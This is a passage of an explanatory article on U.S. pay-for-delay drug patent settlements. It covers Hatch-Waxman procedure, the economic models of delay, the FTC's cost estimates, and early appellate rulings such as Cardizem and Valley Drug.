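# Pay-for-delay patent settlements and paying a rival to stop competing

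## How drug patent law makes a payment to a rival possible

A pay-for-delay settlement ends a patent lawsuit between two drug companies. The company that holds the patent and sells the original drug (the brand) pays a company that wants to sell a cheaper copy (the generic) to stop challenging the patent and stay off the market until an agreed date. Lawyers also use a more neutral name, reverse payment, because the company that sued pays the company it accused, while in most settlements the accused pays. Critics call a reverse payment "pay-for-delay" when it buys later entry.

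The U.S. Supreme Court opened its leading decision on these deals, *FTC v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013), with a bare outline of one. Company A sues Company B for patent infringement, and they settle on terms under which B stays out of the market and A pays B many millions of dollars. The payment is puzzling because a plaintiff with a good case would normally expect to receive money. Most of the explanation lies in the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984, which lawyers call the Hatch-Waxman Act after its two sponsors in Congress.

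### From generic application to lawsuit

To sell a new drug in the United States, a brand-name drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its application includes full reports of its studies of the drug's safety and effectiveness, and the number and expiry date of every patent it could reasonably assert against an unlicensed seller. The FDA publishes these patents in a register called the Orange Book.

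A generic maker takes a shorter route, the Abbreviated New Drug Application. It shows that its product has the same active ingredient as the brand's drug and is biologically equivalent to it, and relies on the brand's studies for the rest. It must also address each patent in the register. It can certify that the brand has listed no patent, that the patent has expired, that it will wait for the patent to expire, or that the patent is invalid or its own product will not infringe it. The last option is called a Paragraph IV challenge because it is fourth in the statutory list.

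A Paragraph IV challenge starts a timetable, which the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section sets out:

1. Within 20 days of the FDA's notice that it has filed the application, the generic must notify the patent owner and the brand, with a detailed statement of why it thinks the patent invalid or not infringed.
2. The brand then has 45 days to sue. Federal law treats the application itself as an act of infringement, so the brand can go to court before the generic has sold anything. If it lets the 45 days pass, the patent no longer holds up approval.
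3. If the brand does sue in time, the FDA must normally withhold approval for 30 months from the day the brand received the notice. The judge may shorten or lengthen this stay if one side fails to cooperate in moving the case along.
4. If the trial court rules for the generic during the stay, approval can take effect on the day of judgment. A final ruling for the brand postpones approval until the patent expires. If 30 months pass with no ruling, the FDA may approve the generic, which must then decide whether to start selling while the suit goes on.

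So the brand gets up to two and a half years of protection by filing a suit, without having to persuade a judge that its patent is valid. The first generic applicant to make a Paragraph IV challenge also gets protection. For 180 days from its first commercial sale, the FDA may not approve a later challenger's copy of the same drug.

The 180-day exclusivity addresses a free-rider problem. A judgment that a patent is invalid opens the market to every generic maker, including those that spent nothing on the lawsuit, so without a reward each would do best to wait for another to sue. *The Law of 180-Day Exclusivity* (Lietzan and Post, 2016) describes the exclusivity as an incentive to challenge patents or design around them. The Supreme Court cited an estimate by the legal scholar C. Scott Hemphill that the 180 days can be worth several hundred million dollars. It also cited a 2006 statement by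 the generic makers' trade association that the vast majority of a generic's potential profits arise in that period. The exclusivity binds only other generic applicants, so the brand can still sell its own generic version, and its promise not to do so can therefore serve as payment.

### Why the money can run backwards

In an ordinary patent suit, the accused company has already sold the product and owes damages on those sales if it loses. Suppose the patent holder demands $100 million and they settle for $40 million. The accused company pays the patent holder, and the $60 million difference reflects the chance that the patent holder would have lost.

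In a Paragraph IV suit, the two sides usually have no damages to bargain over. The alleged infringement is the generic's application for approval, and the patent title of the U.S. Code allows damages only if the generic has commercially made, used, offered or sold the drug. A generic still waiting for approval has usually done none of these. If the brand wins, it gets an order that keeps the generic off the market until the patent expires, but no money. The U.S. Code also bars damages for the generic, whether it sues for a declaration that the patent is invalid or counterclaims to have the brand's patent listing corrected.

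The two sides are then fighting over future income from the drug, and the brand has much more to lose. A generic that loses the case has wasted its legal fees and must wait to sell its version. A brand that loses gives up its monopoly price for the years left on the patent, and that risk is real. A trade association brief in the Actavis case cited a study of the preceding decade's cases in which generics won 82 and lost 89. Those cases reached a decision, so they may not resemble the ones that settled. Because the generic owes no damages, it will not pay to settle, but the brand might pay to avoid the risk of losing.

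The history of AndroGel, a testosterone replacement drug, shows the whole sequence. The FDA approved it in 2000, and its maker, Solvay, obtained a relevant patent in 2003. Later that year Actavis, then called Watson Pharmaceuticals, filed the first generic application, Paddock Laboratories filed another, and Solvay sued both. Thirty months later the FDA approved the Actavis product, but Actavis did not launch it. In 2006 all the parties settled, and Actavis promised to stay off the market until August 31, 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. It also promised $12 million to Paddock and $60 million to Par Pharmaceutical, which had shared Paddock's legal costs in return for a share of any profits. The companies described the money as fees for services, such as promoting AndroGel to urologists. The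 Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, alleged that the services were worth little and that Solvay was paying for the delay.

The position changes if a generic company launches "at risk", after the stay has expired but before the courts have finally ruled on the patent. The company then has sales on which it could owe ruinous damages if it loses in court. A settlement at that stage can include an ordinary discount on a real damages claim. The brand may also be making a large concession even when it appears to pay little or nothing.

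In 2013 the Supreme Court justices disagreed about how peculiar these payments are to drugs. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, saw nothing anomalous in them. He argued that a patent holder facing a counterclaim of invalidity is in effect a defendant, and defendants pay to end claims. The right to sell a product is worth money even if the challenger is not asking for damages. He added that such settlements outside the drug industry are private contracts, so few of them come to light. The majority replied that in the familiar examples a party with a claim for damages receives no more than the claim is worth, whereas here a party with no such claim takes money simply for staying out of the patent holder's market. It also quoted a treatise's statement that such payments are "virtually unheard of outside of pharmaceuticals". Roberts has a point about missing records, but the rule on damages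 and the 180-day prize both give reason to expect these payments in drug cases, whatever happens elsewhere.

### How one settlement holds up later challengers

Paying off one challenger should attract others, because other generic makers will infer that the brand doubts its own patent. In most industries, that prospect would deter a company from making the first payment.

Hatch-Waxman weakens the deterrent because the 180 days run from the first challenger's first sale, not from its approval or any calendar date. If the first challenger agrees to wait nine years before selling, the 180 days do not start until then, and the FDA cannot give final approval to later Paragraph IV applicants in the meantime. According to Cozen O'Connor's *Supreme Court* (2013), a law firm's note on the Actavis ruling, the AndroGel settlement blocked other generics until 180 days after Actavis began selling, unless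 another company defeated the patent. If Actavis started on the agreed date, the block would last until late February 2016.

Congress did provide for a first challenger to forfeit its exclusivity, and one of the grounds is failure to market the drug. The rule is weaker than it sounds. The challenger forfeits only if it has not begun selling by the *later* of two dates:

- the earlier of 75 days after its approval takes effect and 30 months after it applied;
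- 75 days after its patent obstacle has gone, because a court has finally held the patent invalid or not infringed, because a judge has signed a settlement that includes such a finding, or because the brand has withdrawn the patent from the register.

If the generic company drops its challenge in a private settlement, none of the events in the second item occur. The second date therefore never arrives, and the company does not forfeit its exclusivity when the first date passes. Withdrawing its Paragraph IV certification would also forfeit the exclusivity, but a settlement can easily let the company keep the certification on file.

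A later challenger can make the first challenger launch or forfeit its exclusivity by winning a patent case of its own, but the terms are unfavorable. The later challenger needs tentative approval from the FDA and a final judgment on every patent that qualified the first challenger for exclusivity. If the brand sues, the later challenger must also wait out its own 30-month stay. After it wins, the first challenger has 75 days to launch and can still receive the 180 days of exclusivity. If the first challenger forfeits, the exclusivity ends and does not pass to another company. The AndroGel agreement also released Actavis from its promise to delay if another company brought a generic to market sooner, so a rival that won earlier entry would have faced competition from Actavis.

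Roberts doubted that the bottleneck mattered much. Every company that files on the first possible day counts as a first applicant and shares the exclusivity, so a brand might have to pay off many challengers. He cited FTC figures showing an average of 11 first-day applications per drug in 2005. He also argued that a later generic that cannot get exclusivity has about as much reason to sue as a challenger in any other industry, where there is no such bonus, and that a court victory can end its 30-month stay early.

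When several generic companies share first-applicant status, holding back later generics costs the brand-name company more, because any first applicant that refuses to settle and reaches the market starts the 180-day exclusivity period for all of them. A brand-name company can still pay several rivals, as Solvay did when it paid three companies. In other industries, a challenger does not usually need a regulator's approval that another company's unused exclusivity can delay.

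Officials and legislators have treated this bottleneck, which they call "parking" the exclusivity, as a real problem. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner quoted by Bloomberg Law, wrote that such arrangements let the brand and the first generic extend the drug's effective patent life and split the monopoly revenue, though he thought they had become less common. In 2019 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce reported on the BLOCKING Act, a bill that would let the FDA approve a later generic before the first one reaches the market under certain conditions, including that the later application is otherwise ready and at least 30 months have passed since a first applicant filed. Generic makers objected that the bill would punish companies whose applications had merely run into problems. The statute's amendment notes, in a copy hosted by CustomsMobile, list changes into 2026, but none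 that adopts the proposal.

### The antitrust rules that apply to the agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main U.S. antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. A generic maker that drops its patent challenge on its own, because its lawyers think the patent is strong, therefore does not violate section 1, however much buyers lose. A signed settlement leaves little doubt that an agreement exists. If rivals each announce that they will hold back and nobody can produce a contract, the case may depend entirely on whether they agreed.

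Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read section 1 as a ban on *unreasonable* restraints. They have several ways of deciding what is unreasonable:

- Some agreements are **per se illegal**. The court condemns them by type, without asking about effects or listening to justifications. Price-fixing between competitors is the standard case, and the Supreme Court has held an agreement between competitors to divide up territories unlawful on its face.
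- Under the **rule of reason** the plaintiff must first show harm to competition, usually with evidence that the defendants have market power, meaning the power to keep prices above the competitive level. The defendants may then offer a justification. The plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive arrangement would have served the same purpose, and the court weighs what is left.
- A **quick look** shortens the inquiry. The court presumes harm and the defendants must produce evidence that the agreement helps competition. The Supreme Court reserves this for arrangements whose harm would be plain to someone with a rudimentary grasp of economics.

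The choice of antitrust standard often decides the outcome, because a full inquiry under the rule of reason is slow and costly for the plaintiff, while a per se case can end once the plaintiff proves the agreement. The Supreme Court chose the rule of reason for reverse payments in 2013, rejecting the FTC's request for a quick look.

Whether courts judge a restraint under the rule of reason or treat it as per se illegal depends largely on whether it is ancillary or naked. Suppose someone buys a bakery and the seller promises not to open another one across the street for two years. The promise limits competition, but without it the buyer might not get the customers he paid for. It is therefore ancillary to a legitimate sale, and courts judge it under the rule of reason. If one baker pays another to close, and the promise to close supports no sale or joint business, the restraint is naked. Between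 competitors, a naked restraint is normally per se illegal.

A drug patent settlement is hard to classify under antitrust law. Ending a lawsuit is a legitimate purpose, and a valid patent entitles its owner to keep an infringing rival out. The appeals court that ruled for Solvay accepted that antitrust law typically prohibits paying a potential competitor not to enter a market, but it let the AndroGel deal stand because one of the parties owned a patent.

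Several kinds of plaintiff can bring these cases. The Department of Justice can bring criminal charges or civil suits under the Sherman Act. The FTC acts under section 5 of the FTC Act, which covers practices that violate the Sherman Act. In *FTC v. Actavis and the Future of Reverse Payment Cases*, Joshua Wright (2013), then an FTC commissioner, expected further challenges from the Commission, the states and private plaintiffs, and noted how much the ruling had left for trial courts to work out. Since 2003, companies that settle a Paragraph IV suit have had to file the terms with both federal agencies, so the agencies do not have to search for the agreements.

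Private plaintiffs can recover treble damages, which are three times their proven loss. Under federal law, with few exceptions, only those who bought directly from the companies involved can recover these damages. In the drug trade, direct buyers are mostly wholesalers. Insurers and patients, who buy further down the chain, generally have to rely on the laws of states that let indirect buyers sue. State attorneys general can also sue on behalf of residents.

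A judge of any agreement that pays a rival to hold back, with or without a patent, may have to answer these questions:

1. What did the payment buy, and what did it cost the people who use the product?
2. Which legal test applies?
3. Did the payer hand over something large, in cash or in another form, that saved legal fees and fair pay for services cannot explain?
4. Did the agreement harm competition, does any justification hold up, and how much do the parties owe?
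5. Would the answer differ under a stricter law, such as those of the European Union and California?
6. What happens when no patent stands behind the promise to stay out?
7. Does it matter if the paid company is an AI developer and the stated reason for its pause is safety?
8. Could the parties have obtained legal permission beforehand?

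## What a payment for delay buys, in theory and in measured cost

A brand that pays a generic company to wait buys extra time as the drug's only seller. How much extra time is hard to tell because it depends on when the generic would have entered without the deal. Solvay's AndroGel settlement, for example, brought competition forward by 65 months if the patent was certain to survive the lawsuit, but delayed it by nine years if the patent was worthless. Economists therefore compare the agreed entry date with the average entry date expected if the lawsuit had continued.

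### One patent with ten years left

Suppose a brand's patent has ten years to run and the brand has a 60% chance of winning its suit against a generic. The generic waits ten years if the brand wins and enters at once if the brand loses, so it waits an average of six years (60% of ten).

As the only seller, the brand earns $1,000 million a year. After the generic enters, the brand earns $400 million a year and the generic $100 million. Together they earn half of what the brand earned alone, because competition pushes the price down. Leaving aside legal costs and interest, their profits over the ten years are:

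| Outcome | Brand | Generic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit, on average | $7,600M | $400M | $8,000M |
| Entry at year 6, no payment | $7,600M | $400M | $8,000M |
| Entry at year 10, no payment | $10,000M | $0 | $10,000M |
| Entry at year 10, brand pays $1,400M | $8,600M | $1,400M | $10,000M |

Delaying generic entry from year 6 to year 10 earns the brand an extra $2,400 million and costs the generic $400 million. Any payment between those two sums leaves both companies better off. Together they gain $2,000 million, which comes from the patients, insurers and public health programs that pay the monopoly price for four more years. Patients who go without the drug because of its price also lose, though no company gains from that.

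The two companies would still agree to delay entry until year 10 if the patent were weaker. If the brand had only a 20% chance of winning, the generic would enter at year 2 on average. Waiting until year 10 would gain the brand $4,800 million and cost the generic $800 million, so the generic could ask for a larger payment. Elhauge and Krueger (2012), in *Solving the Patent Settlement Puzzle*, concluded that without the threat of antitrust liability the companies would always want to delay entry until the end of the patent term, however weak the patent. Weak patents are common enough for this to matter. They cite three counts of decided cases, in which patent holders lost 48%, 70% and 73% of the time.

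Without a payment, the companies can bargain only over the generic's entry date, which the brand wants later and the generic wants earlier. If each would save $10 million in legal costs by settling, the brand will accept entry up to about six days before year 6, and the generic will wait up to about five weeks after it. They will therefore agree on a date close to the average outcome of the lawsuit. If the brand can pay the generic, both prefer the latest possible date and bargain only over how to divide the profit.

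Paying a rival cash to wait is one of several ways to share a monopoly. In an early draft, *Antitrust Limits to Patent Settlements* (2001), the economist Carl Shapiro also lists a merger, a joint venture in which the two companies do not compete, and a license with a high royalty on each unit sold. The royalty keeps the rival's price up, and the patent holder compensates the rival with a fixed sum.

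The example has only one generic, while a successful drug may attract many. *The Actavis Inference* (Edlin, Hemphill and colleagues, 2015) modeled a market with several generics waiting to enter and found that the brand then has more reason to pay the first one. If full competition would cut the brand's profit to $100 million a year and the first generic's to $30 million, a year's delay gains the brand $900 million and costs the first generic only $30 million. Bruce Kobayashi, Joshua Wright and two co-authors had reached contrary conclusions about markets with several generics. The arithmetic supports Edlin and colleagues' conclusion as long as paying the first generic holds back the others, which the 180-day exclusivity often ensures.

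### Working back from the payment to the delay

In a real case, nobody can observe the 60%. Each company has its own estimate, but if courts relied on those estimates, lawyers would soon write down ones that helped their clients. An antitrust court could try the patent case itself, but that would defeat the purpose of settling. Elhauge and Krueger add that a judge who studies a patent closely will conclude that it is either valid or invalid, and will find it hard to say how likely another court was to disagree.

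The payment is easier to observe, and economists have worked out how to infer delay from it. Their standard comes from the published version of Shapiro's *Antitrust Limits to Patent Settlements* (2003), which proposed that a settlement must leave consumers at least as well off as they would have been if the litigation had continued. Edlin, Hemphill, Hovenkamp and Shapiro (2013) turned this standard into a simple model of the brand's choice. Harris, Murphy and colleagues (2014) restated the model in *Activating Actavis* to criticize it.

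Let T be the years left on the patent and p the brand's chance of winning, so that litigation would lead to generic entry at year p × T on average. Let M and B be the brand's yearly profits before and after entry. In a settlement, the brand saves legal costs of C, pays the generic company X, and agrees to entry at year E.

- If the brand litigates, it expects to earn M for p × T years and B for the rest, less C.
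- If it settles, it earns M for E years and B for the rest, less X.

The brand settles only if the settlement pays at least as well. Subtracting the litigation profit from the settlement profit gives the condition

(M − B) × (E − p × T) ≥ X − C

and dividing by M − B gives

E − p × T ≥ (X − C) / (M − B).

The left side is the delay beyond the average entry date. The right side does not contain p, so an outsider can calculate the minimum delay without knowing how strong the patent is. If the brand in the example pays $610 million and saves $10 million in legal costs, the minimum delay is $600 million divided by $600 million a year, or one year. Whether the brand expected entry at year 2 or year 6, it would not pay $610 million unless the settlement delayed entry by at least a year beyond that date.

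The real delay may be much longer. The generic loses only $100 million for each year it waits, so $610 million is more than enough to keep it out from year 6 until the patent expires. The formula is therefore better at showing that a payment bought delay than how much it bought.

Elhauge and Krueger found that settlements without a payment usually delay entry too, contrary to what most people in the field assumed. The example suggests that one reason is that the generic has less at stake each year than the brand, so it will give up more time to save the same legal costs. The acceptable entry dates ran from six days before year 6 to five weeks after it. These delays are much shorter than the four years that a payment can buy.

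Elhauge and Krueger also showed that the inference holds even if the two companies disagree about the patent or about the drug's future profits. The brand will not pay more than its legal costs unless entry comes later than it expected by its own estimate. If the generic thinks the patent is weaker than the brand does, the agreed date is also later than the generic expected. If the generic thinks the patent is stronger, the companies could have settled without a payment by choosing an entry date between their two estimates.

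The simple model also leaves out the time a lawsuit takes. If the suit in the example lasts two years and the generic stays out meanwhile, average entry moves to year 6.8. If the generic instead launches at risk on the first day and withdraws if it loses, the brand has the market to itself for only 4.8 years on average, though it can claim damages for the generic's early sales. These dates matter to buyers, but the reward that a 60% chance of winning would justify stays at six years of exclusivity. Elhauge and Krueger proved that if a payment exceeds the brand's expected legal costs, the agreed entry date is later, by the brand's own estimate, than both the average date under litigation and the date its chance of winning would justify.

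The proof assumes that a generic that launches at risk could pay any damages it owed. If it could not, the brand might pay to avoid losses it would never recover in court. The proof also assumes that the payment has no other legitimate purpose, such as buying services from the generic.

### What if the brand is afraid of losing?

The model treats the brand as risk-neutral, meaning the brand values a 60% chance of $1,000 million at exactly $600 million. Harris and colleagues objected that a company may pay for certainty, because one drug may bring in much of its profit and its managers cannot spread their careers over many companies as shareholders spread their money. A definite entry date also helps the company plan its research and marketing. They treat the value of avoiding this risk as a further cost of litigation, which adds to C in the formula and reduces the delay that a payment implies.

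The $610 million payment would imply no delay only if the brand valued certainty at $600 million, a tenth of the $6,000 million difference between winning and losing the suit. A company that depends on this one drug might pay that much for certainty, but a large company with many products has less reason to.

In reply, Edlin, Hemphill and colleagues (2014), in *Actavis and Error Costs*, pointed out that a brand so anxious about the lawsuit would accept an early entry date without paying anything. If the brand in the example values certainty at $600 million, it will agree to entry just before year 5 without paying, and the generic will gladly take that date. Each $600 million the brand pays makes the earliest date it will accept a year later. Edlin and colleagues therefore compare a settlement with both the average outcome of litigation and the settlement the companies would have made without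 a large payment. If entry comes later than in either one, buyers are worse off.

They also argued that the companies would not stop at a date that was good for buyers. In a deal with a large payment and generic entry at year 5, moving entry to year 6 might gain the brand $600 million and cost the generic $100 million, so both would prefer a larger payment and the later date. The same is true of each later year until the patent expires. Edlin and colleagues call this path the "Ray of Delay". Only the risk of antitrust liability keeps the companies from delaying entry until the patent expires, and that risk is small if a plaintiff must first prove how likely each side was to win the patent case. This reply works even if the brand is risk-averse, since it depends only on the brand losing more from entry than the generic gains.

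### Settlements that need a payment

Harris and colleagues also constructed a case in which the companies cannot settle without a payment. A patent has 100 months left, and the brand correctly believes it has a 70% chance of winning, so litigation would bring generic entry at month 70 on average. The generic is too optimistic and gives itself a 50% chance. Given legal costs and the brand's dislike of risk, the brand will not accept entry before month 60, and the generic will not wait beyond month 55.

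A payment can close this gap because the same sum delays the entry date the generic company would accept by more than the date the brand would accept. With the profits in the earlier example, $100 million would persuade the generic company to wait another year, while the brand would need only two more months on the market alone to earn it back. In the case Harris and colleagues drew up, the dates meet at month 65. The payment is larger than the brand's legal costs, yet buyers get the generic five months sooner than they could expect from the lawsuit.

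Edlin and colleagues accepted that such a settlement would be good for buyers, but answered that it requires both a risk-averse brand and an overly optimistic generic, and that companies in this position could try to prove it in their defense. Under the formula, the generic's optimism can explain why it demands money, but a risk-neutral brand still will not pay more than it saves unless the settlement sets entry later than the brand otherwise expects.

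The same answer applies to much of what economists have written about private information. *Antitrust Policy toward Agreements that Settle Patent Litigation* (Bigelow and Willig, 2004) examines whether a payment to the generic is a reliable sign of harm. It notes that some settlements prolong a monopoly, while others bring competition sooner than a lawsuit probably would. A brand may know more than the generic about how long the drug will go on selling. A generic that fears the market will disappear before its entry date may refuse a reasonable date and insist on cash. This explains why the generic might want a payment, but not why the brand would give up more than its legal costs if it gained no extra delay in generic entry.

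However, the brand may underrate its patent and pay for an entry date that seems late to its managers but is earlier than the true odds would give. Hovenkamp and Lemus, in *Antitrust Limits on Patent Settlements*, call the companies' expectations private and impossible to verify. They propose that courts look at the economic structure of the contract, which they claim can show whether a settlement is acceptable whatever the companies believed.

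Harris and colleagues also mention the arrival of a third company with a different drug. Suppose both sides expect such a drug to take over the market after year 8 of the ten-year patent. The last two years are then worth little to the brand, and its 60% chance of keeping the first eight is worth 4.8 years. It would pay $120 million above its legal costs for entry at year 5. Buyers would lose slightly from this settlement, even though average entry under litigation is later, at year 6. A generic is of little use to them in the last two years, when they already have the new drug. In the first eight years, the settlement gives them three years of generic competition, while the lawsuit would give them 3.2 on average.

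Drug companies often settle patent suits without a payment for delay. The FTC's *Pay-for-Delay* (2010), a study by the agency's staff, counted 218 final settlements between brands and generics in fiscal years 2004 to 2009. In 152 of them, or 70%, the brand did not combine compensation with a delay in entry. Edlin and colleagues made a related point in 2013, that the overwhelming majority of patent suits settle. Harris and colleagues answered that most of those suits probably never needed a payment, so they are no guide to the ones that settled with one. For the same reason, the FTC's count cannot show how the other 66 would have ended without a payment. But when a settlement fails, the lawsuit continues, and buyers get the average entry date they would have had if no settlement had been attempted. They lose only if the settlement would have brought the generic in sooner, and companies free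 to pay have little reason to choose such a date.

### Would a ban discourage challenges and research?

A generic has more reason to challenge a patent if it can hope for a payment. In the example, its challenge is worth $400 million on average if it has to win in court or settle on a fair date, and $1,400 million if it receives the payment in the table. A ban on payments might therefore lead to fewer challenges, and some patents that a court would have struck down might never be challenged.

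The loss of incentive would hardly matter for a large drug, since $400 million is still far more than a lawsuit costs, but it could matter for a small one. If every profit in the example were a hundredth of the size, the challenge would be worth $4 million, and a generic facing legal costs of $10 million would not bring it unless it expected to be paid. But a challenge that ends with a payment and entry at year 10 does not help buyers, so they would not be harmed if the generic never brought it. FTC staff expected very little effect on challenges. Only 24% of the settlements they used for their forecast combined payment with delay, so generics could not have been counting on such a deal.

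Others worry about the brand's incentives. Langenfeld (2013), in *Evaluating the Size of Reverse Payments*, warned that condemning settlements solely for the size of the payment could harm innovation. Harris and colleagues noted that uncertainty about a company's income can reduce the money available for research. Elhauge and Krueger assume that Congress has set the right reward for a valid patent, so a patent with a 60% chance of surviving deserves 60% of that reward, and a payment that secures the full ten years of exclusivity gives the brand too much. Even if the reward for inventing drugs is too low, pay-for-delay is a poor remedy, because the companies gain most from it when the patent is weak.

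Most participants in this dispute have worked for one side or the other. Hemphill and Shapiro have been consultants and possible expert witnesses in reverse-payment cases, and Herbert Hovenkamp has advised in one. Elhauge has been an expert witness for both plaintiffs and defendants, and Krueger has consulted for plaintiffs. Bigelow and Willig began their research in connection with work involving Schering-Plough, a drugmaker whose settlements the FTC had challenged.

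### How much delay, and at what cost?

The best-known measurements come from a 2010 FTC staff study of settlements that companies filed with the agency between January 2004 and September 2009. Staff identified 66 settlements that combined compensation to the generic company with a delay in its entry. In 51 of these, the generic company was the first to challenge the patent, so the settlement could also hold back later generics.

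To estimate the extra delay, staff measured the time from the signing of each settlement to the generic's entry date. If a drug had several settlements, they used only the one with the earliest date. They compared the averages, giving more weight to drugs with higher sales. Settlements with a payment kept generics out for nearly 17 months longer than settlements without one. Staff calculated a less than 1% chance that a difference this large would arise at random.

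The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the payments may not have caused all of it. Companies chose which cases to settle with money, and those cases may have involved stronger patents or patents with more years left, either of which would delay entry even without a payment. Staff checked that annual sales followed a similar pattern in the two groups but did not report a similar check on the patents. On the other hand, the figure may be too low, because if settlements without a payment usually cause some delay, as Elhauge and Krueger found, the study compared paid settlements with a group that was already somewhat late.

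Staff used the 17 months to forecast what consumers would save if these settlements stopped:

1. About a year after the first generic enters, generics fill about 90% of prescriptions at prices 85% below the brand's old price. Buyers therefore save about 77% of what they used to spend.
2. Brand-name drugs with $90 billion in annual sales faced Paragraph IV challenges that could still settle.
3. About 15% of these drugs would reach a settlement each year, which comes to $13.5 billion in sales.
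4. About 24% of those settlements would combine a payment with delay, which leaves $3.2 billion in sales.
5. A saving of 77% on $3.2 billion, over a delay of 1.42 years, comes to about $3.5 billion.

On the same assumptions, a 17-month delay in generic competition for a drug with annual sales of $1 billion would cost buyers about $1.09 billion. The FTC's often-quoted figure of $35 billion over ten years is the annual estimate multiplied by ten.

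The estimate varies widely with the assumptions. Staff estimated $0.6 billion a year if 7% of drugs settle each year with a delay of six months, and $7.5 billion if 18% settle with a delay of two and a half years. They regarded $3.5 billion as conservative, partly because their sales data left out injectable drugs and some kinds of buyers. The study's central number is a weighted average in most of the text but a median in the final calculation.

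Staff assumed that people would buy the same amount of the drug whether or not it became cheaper. The $3.5 billion is therefore the extra money buyers pay, most of which goes to the drug companies. It does not include the harm to patients who go without treatment because of the price.

Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2010), a law firm's note published soon after the study, called the study a political document, part of an effort to get Congress to enact a ban that the FTC had failed to win in court. The study does recommend legislation, and an earlier version of its cost estimate appeared in a speech by FTC chairman Jon Leibowitz, subtitled "The $35 Billion Solution". That is a reason to examine its assumptions closely, but it does not show that any of them is wrong. According to GaBI Online's *Battle over 'pay-for-delay' deals continues* (2010), Leibowitz also relied on a Congressional Budget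 Office forecast of nearly $2 billion in savings, and a new report that year cast doubt on the figures behind his claims.

FTC staff found no settlements combining payment and delay in fiscal 2004, 3 in 2005, 14 in each of 2006 and 2007, 16 in 2008 and 19 in 2009. PharmTech's *FTC Finds 60% Increase in Pay-to-Delay Deals* gives 31 for fiscal 2010, covering 22 brand-name products with combined annual sales of about $9.3 billion. PYMNTS reported that the number fell to 28 in 2011 and rose to 40 in 2012. Nearly half of the 2012 deals included a no-authorized-generic promise, in which the brand-name company agrees not to sell its own generic version.

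FTC staff linked the increase to the courts. An appeals court had ruled in 2003 that these settlements were automatically illegal, and from 2005 other appeals courts began to allow them. The timing fits, and given the profits from delay, one would expect more paid settlements when the legal risk falls. But companies were also settling more patent suits of every kind. The share of challenged drugs that reached a settlement each year rose from 7% to 18% between fiscal 2004 and 2008, so part of the increase in paid settlements may reflect the growth in settlements overall.

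The FTC's *Pay-for-Delay* web page still gives the cost to consumers and taxpayers as $3.5 billion a year. Staff estimated that figure from drug sales and settlements in fiscal 2004 to 2008, when several appeals courts allowed the practice. The Supreme Court's 2013 ruling made large payments riskier, so the cost today could be quite different.

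## How the courts settled on a legal test in FTC v. Actavis

Before 2013, the legal risk of a reverse payment depended largely on which federal appeals court heard the case. These courts, called circuits, mostly cover groups of states and can read the same statute differently until the Supreme Court settles the matter. By July 2012, six circuits had considered reverse payments, according to a count by the law firm Duane Morris. Three had found that the payments could violate antitrust law, while the other three allowed them as long as the settlement kept the generic off the market no more than the patent could have.

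### Condemning the payment outright

The harshest ruling concerned Cardizem CD, a once-a-day drug for angina and high blood pressure. The patent on its active ingredient expired in 1992. Its maker, Hoechst Marion Roussel (HMR), then obtained a license to a new patent that covered only the drug's release rate, at no more than 45% within 18 hours. In April 1996 Andrx, the first generic challenger, amended its application to specify a version that releases at least 55% in that time, but HMR continued its infringement suit.

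In September 1997 the FDA told Andrx that it would approve the generic as soon as the 30-month stay ended. Nine days later Andrx and HMR signed an agreement. Andrx would stay off the market until it won a final ruling in the patent case or one of the companies' licensing options took effect. In return, HMR would pay it $10 million a quarter from the day of FDA approval. If Andrx won, HMR would raise the total to $100 million a year, which the companies agreed was the profit Andrx would have made by selling. Andrx also promised to keep its 180-day exclusivity, so later generics had to wait as well. The FDA approved the product in July 1998, but Andrx did not sell it. By the time the companies ended the agreement in June 1999, HMR had paid $89.83 million.

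The Eastern District of Michigan, a federal trial court, concluded in *In Re Cardizem CD Antitrust Litigation* (2000) that the agreement gave HMR the entire U.S. market and was per se illegal. The Sixth Circuit agreed on appeal in *In re Cardizem CD Antitrust Litigation* (2003). Competitors may not divide territory between them, and HMR had paid its competitor to leave it the whole country. Because the judges treated the agreement as per se illegal, the companies' claims that it did no harm or helped competition were irrelevant.

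HMR's patent did not change the result. The judges accepted that a company may profit from the monopoly a patent gives it, but distinguished this from adding to the patent's power by paying the only potential competitor $40 million a year. They also thought a jury could conclude that HMR lacked confidence in its patent, because otherwise it would not have spent $89 million on a result that the patent and the lawsuit had already achieved.

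This approach is weak because the court never considered how likely HMR was to win the patent case. If HMR was bound to win, buyers lost little or nothing from the agreement. The Sixth Circuit admitted that any per se rule will sometimes condemn an agreement that a full inquiry would have cleared, and it accepted those mistakes in exchange for clear rules and shorter trials. But the Supreme Court reserves per se rules for agreements familiar enough that judges can predict how a full inquiry would end, and reverse payments were still new to the courts in 2003.

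The Cardizem agreement was also extreme. It did not end the patent suit, so it lacked the usual benefit of a settlement. A trial judge in New York, who distinguished the case that same year, pointed out that the agreement had even kept Andrx from selling versions of the drug that might not infringe the patent.

### The scope-of-the-patent test

Three months after the Cardizem ruling, the Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite result on similar facts. Abbott Laboratories sold Hytrin, a drug for high blood pressure and enlarged prostate. It sued Geneva Pharmaceuticals over a generic tablet but, apparently by oversight, did not sue over Geneva's capsule, which the FDA approved in March 1998. On April 1, Abbott agreed to pay Geneva $4.5 million a month to keep both products off the market. A day earlier, it had signed a similar agreement with another generic maker, Zenith, whose payments rose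 to $6 million a quarter.

Five months later a court held Abbott's patent invalid because the form of the drug it covered had been on sale for more than a year before Abbott applied for the patent. The agreement still barred Geneva from the market because it lasted until the patent case reached a judgment that could not be appealed. The companies ended both agreements in August 1999, apparently because of an FTC investigation.

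Drug buyers sued, and a trial court found the agreements per se illegal. Judge Anderson reversed that ruling in *Valley Drug Company v. Geneva Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2003). If Abbott had simply paid potential competitors each month to stay out, he wrote, "we would readily affirm". But Abbott owned a patent, and a patent owner may lawfully keep everyone else from selling its invention. It may even license one company for the East and another for the West, which would normally be an illegal division of territory. Geneva admitted that its tablet infringed the patent if the patent was valid, and the patent ran until October 2014, so a promise to stay out for part of that time could not be per se illegal.

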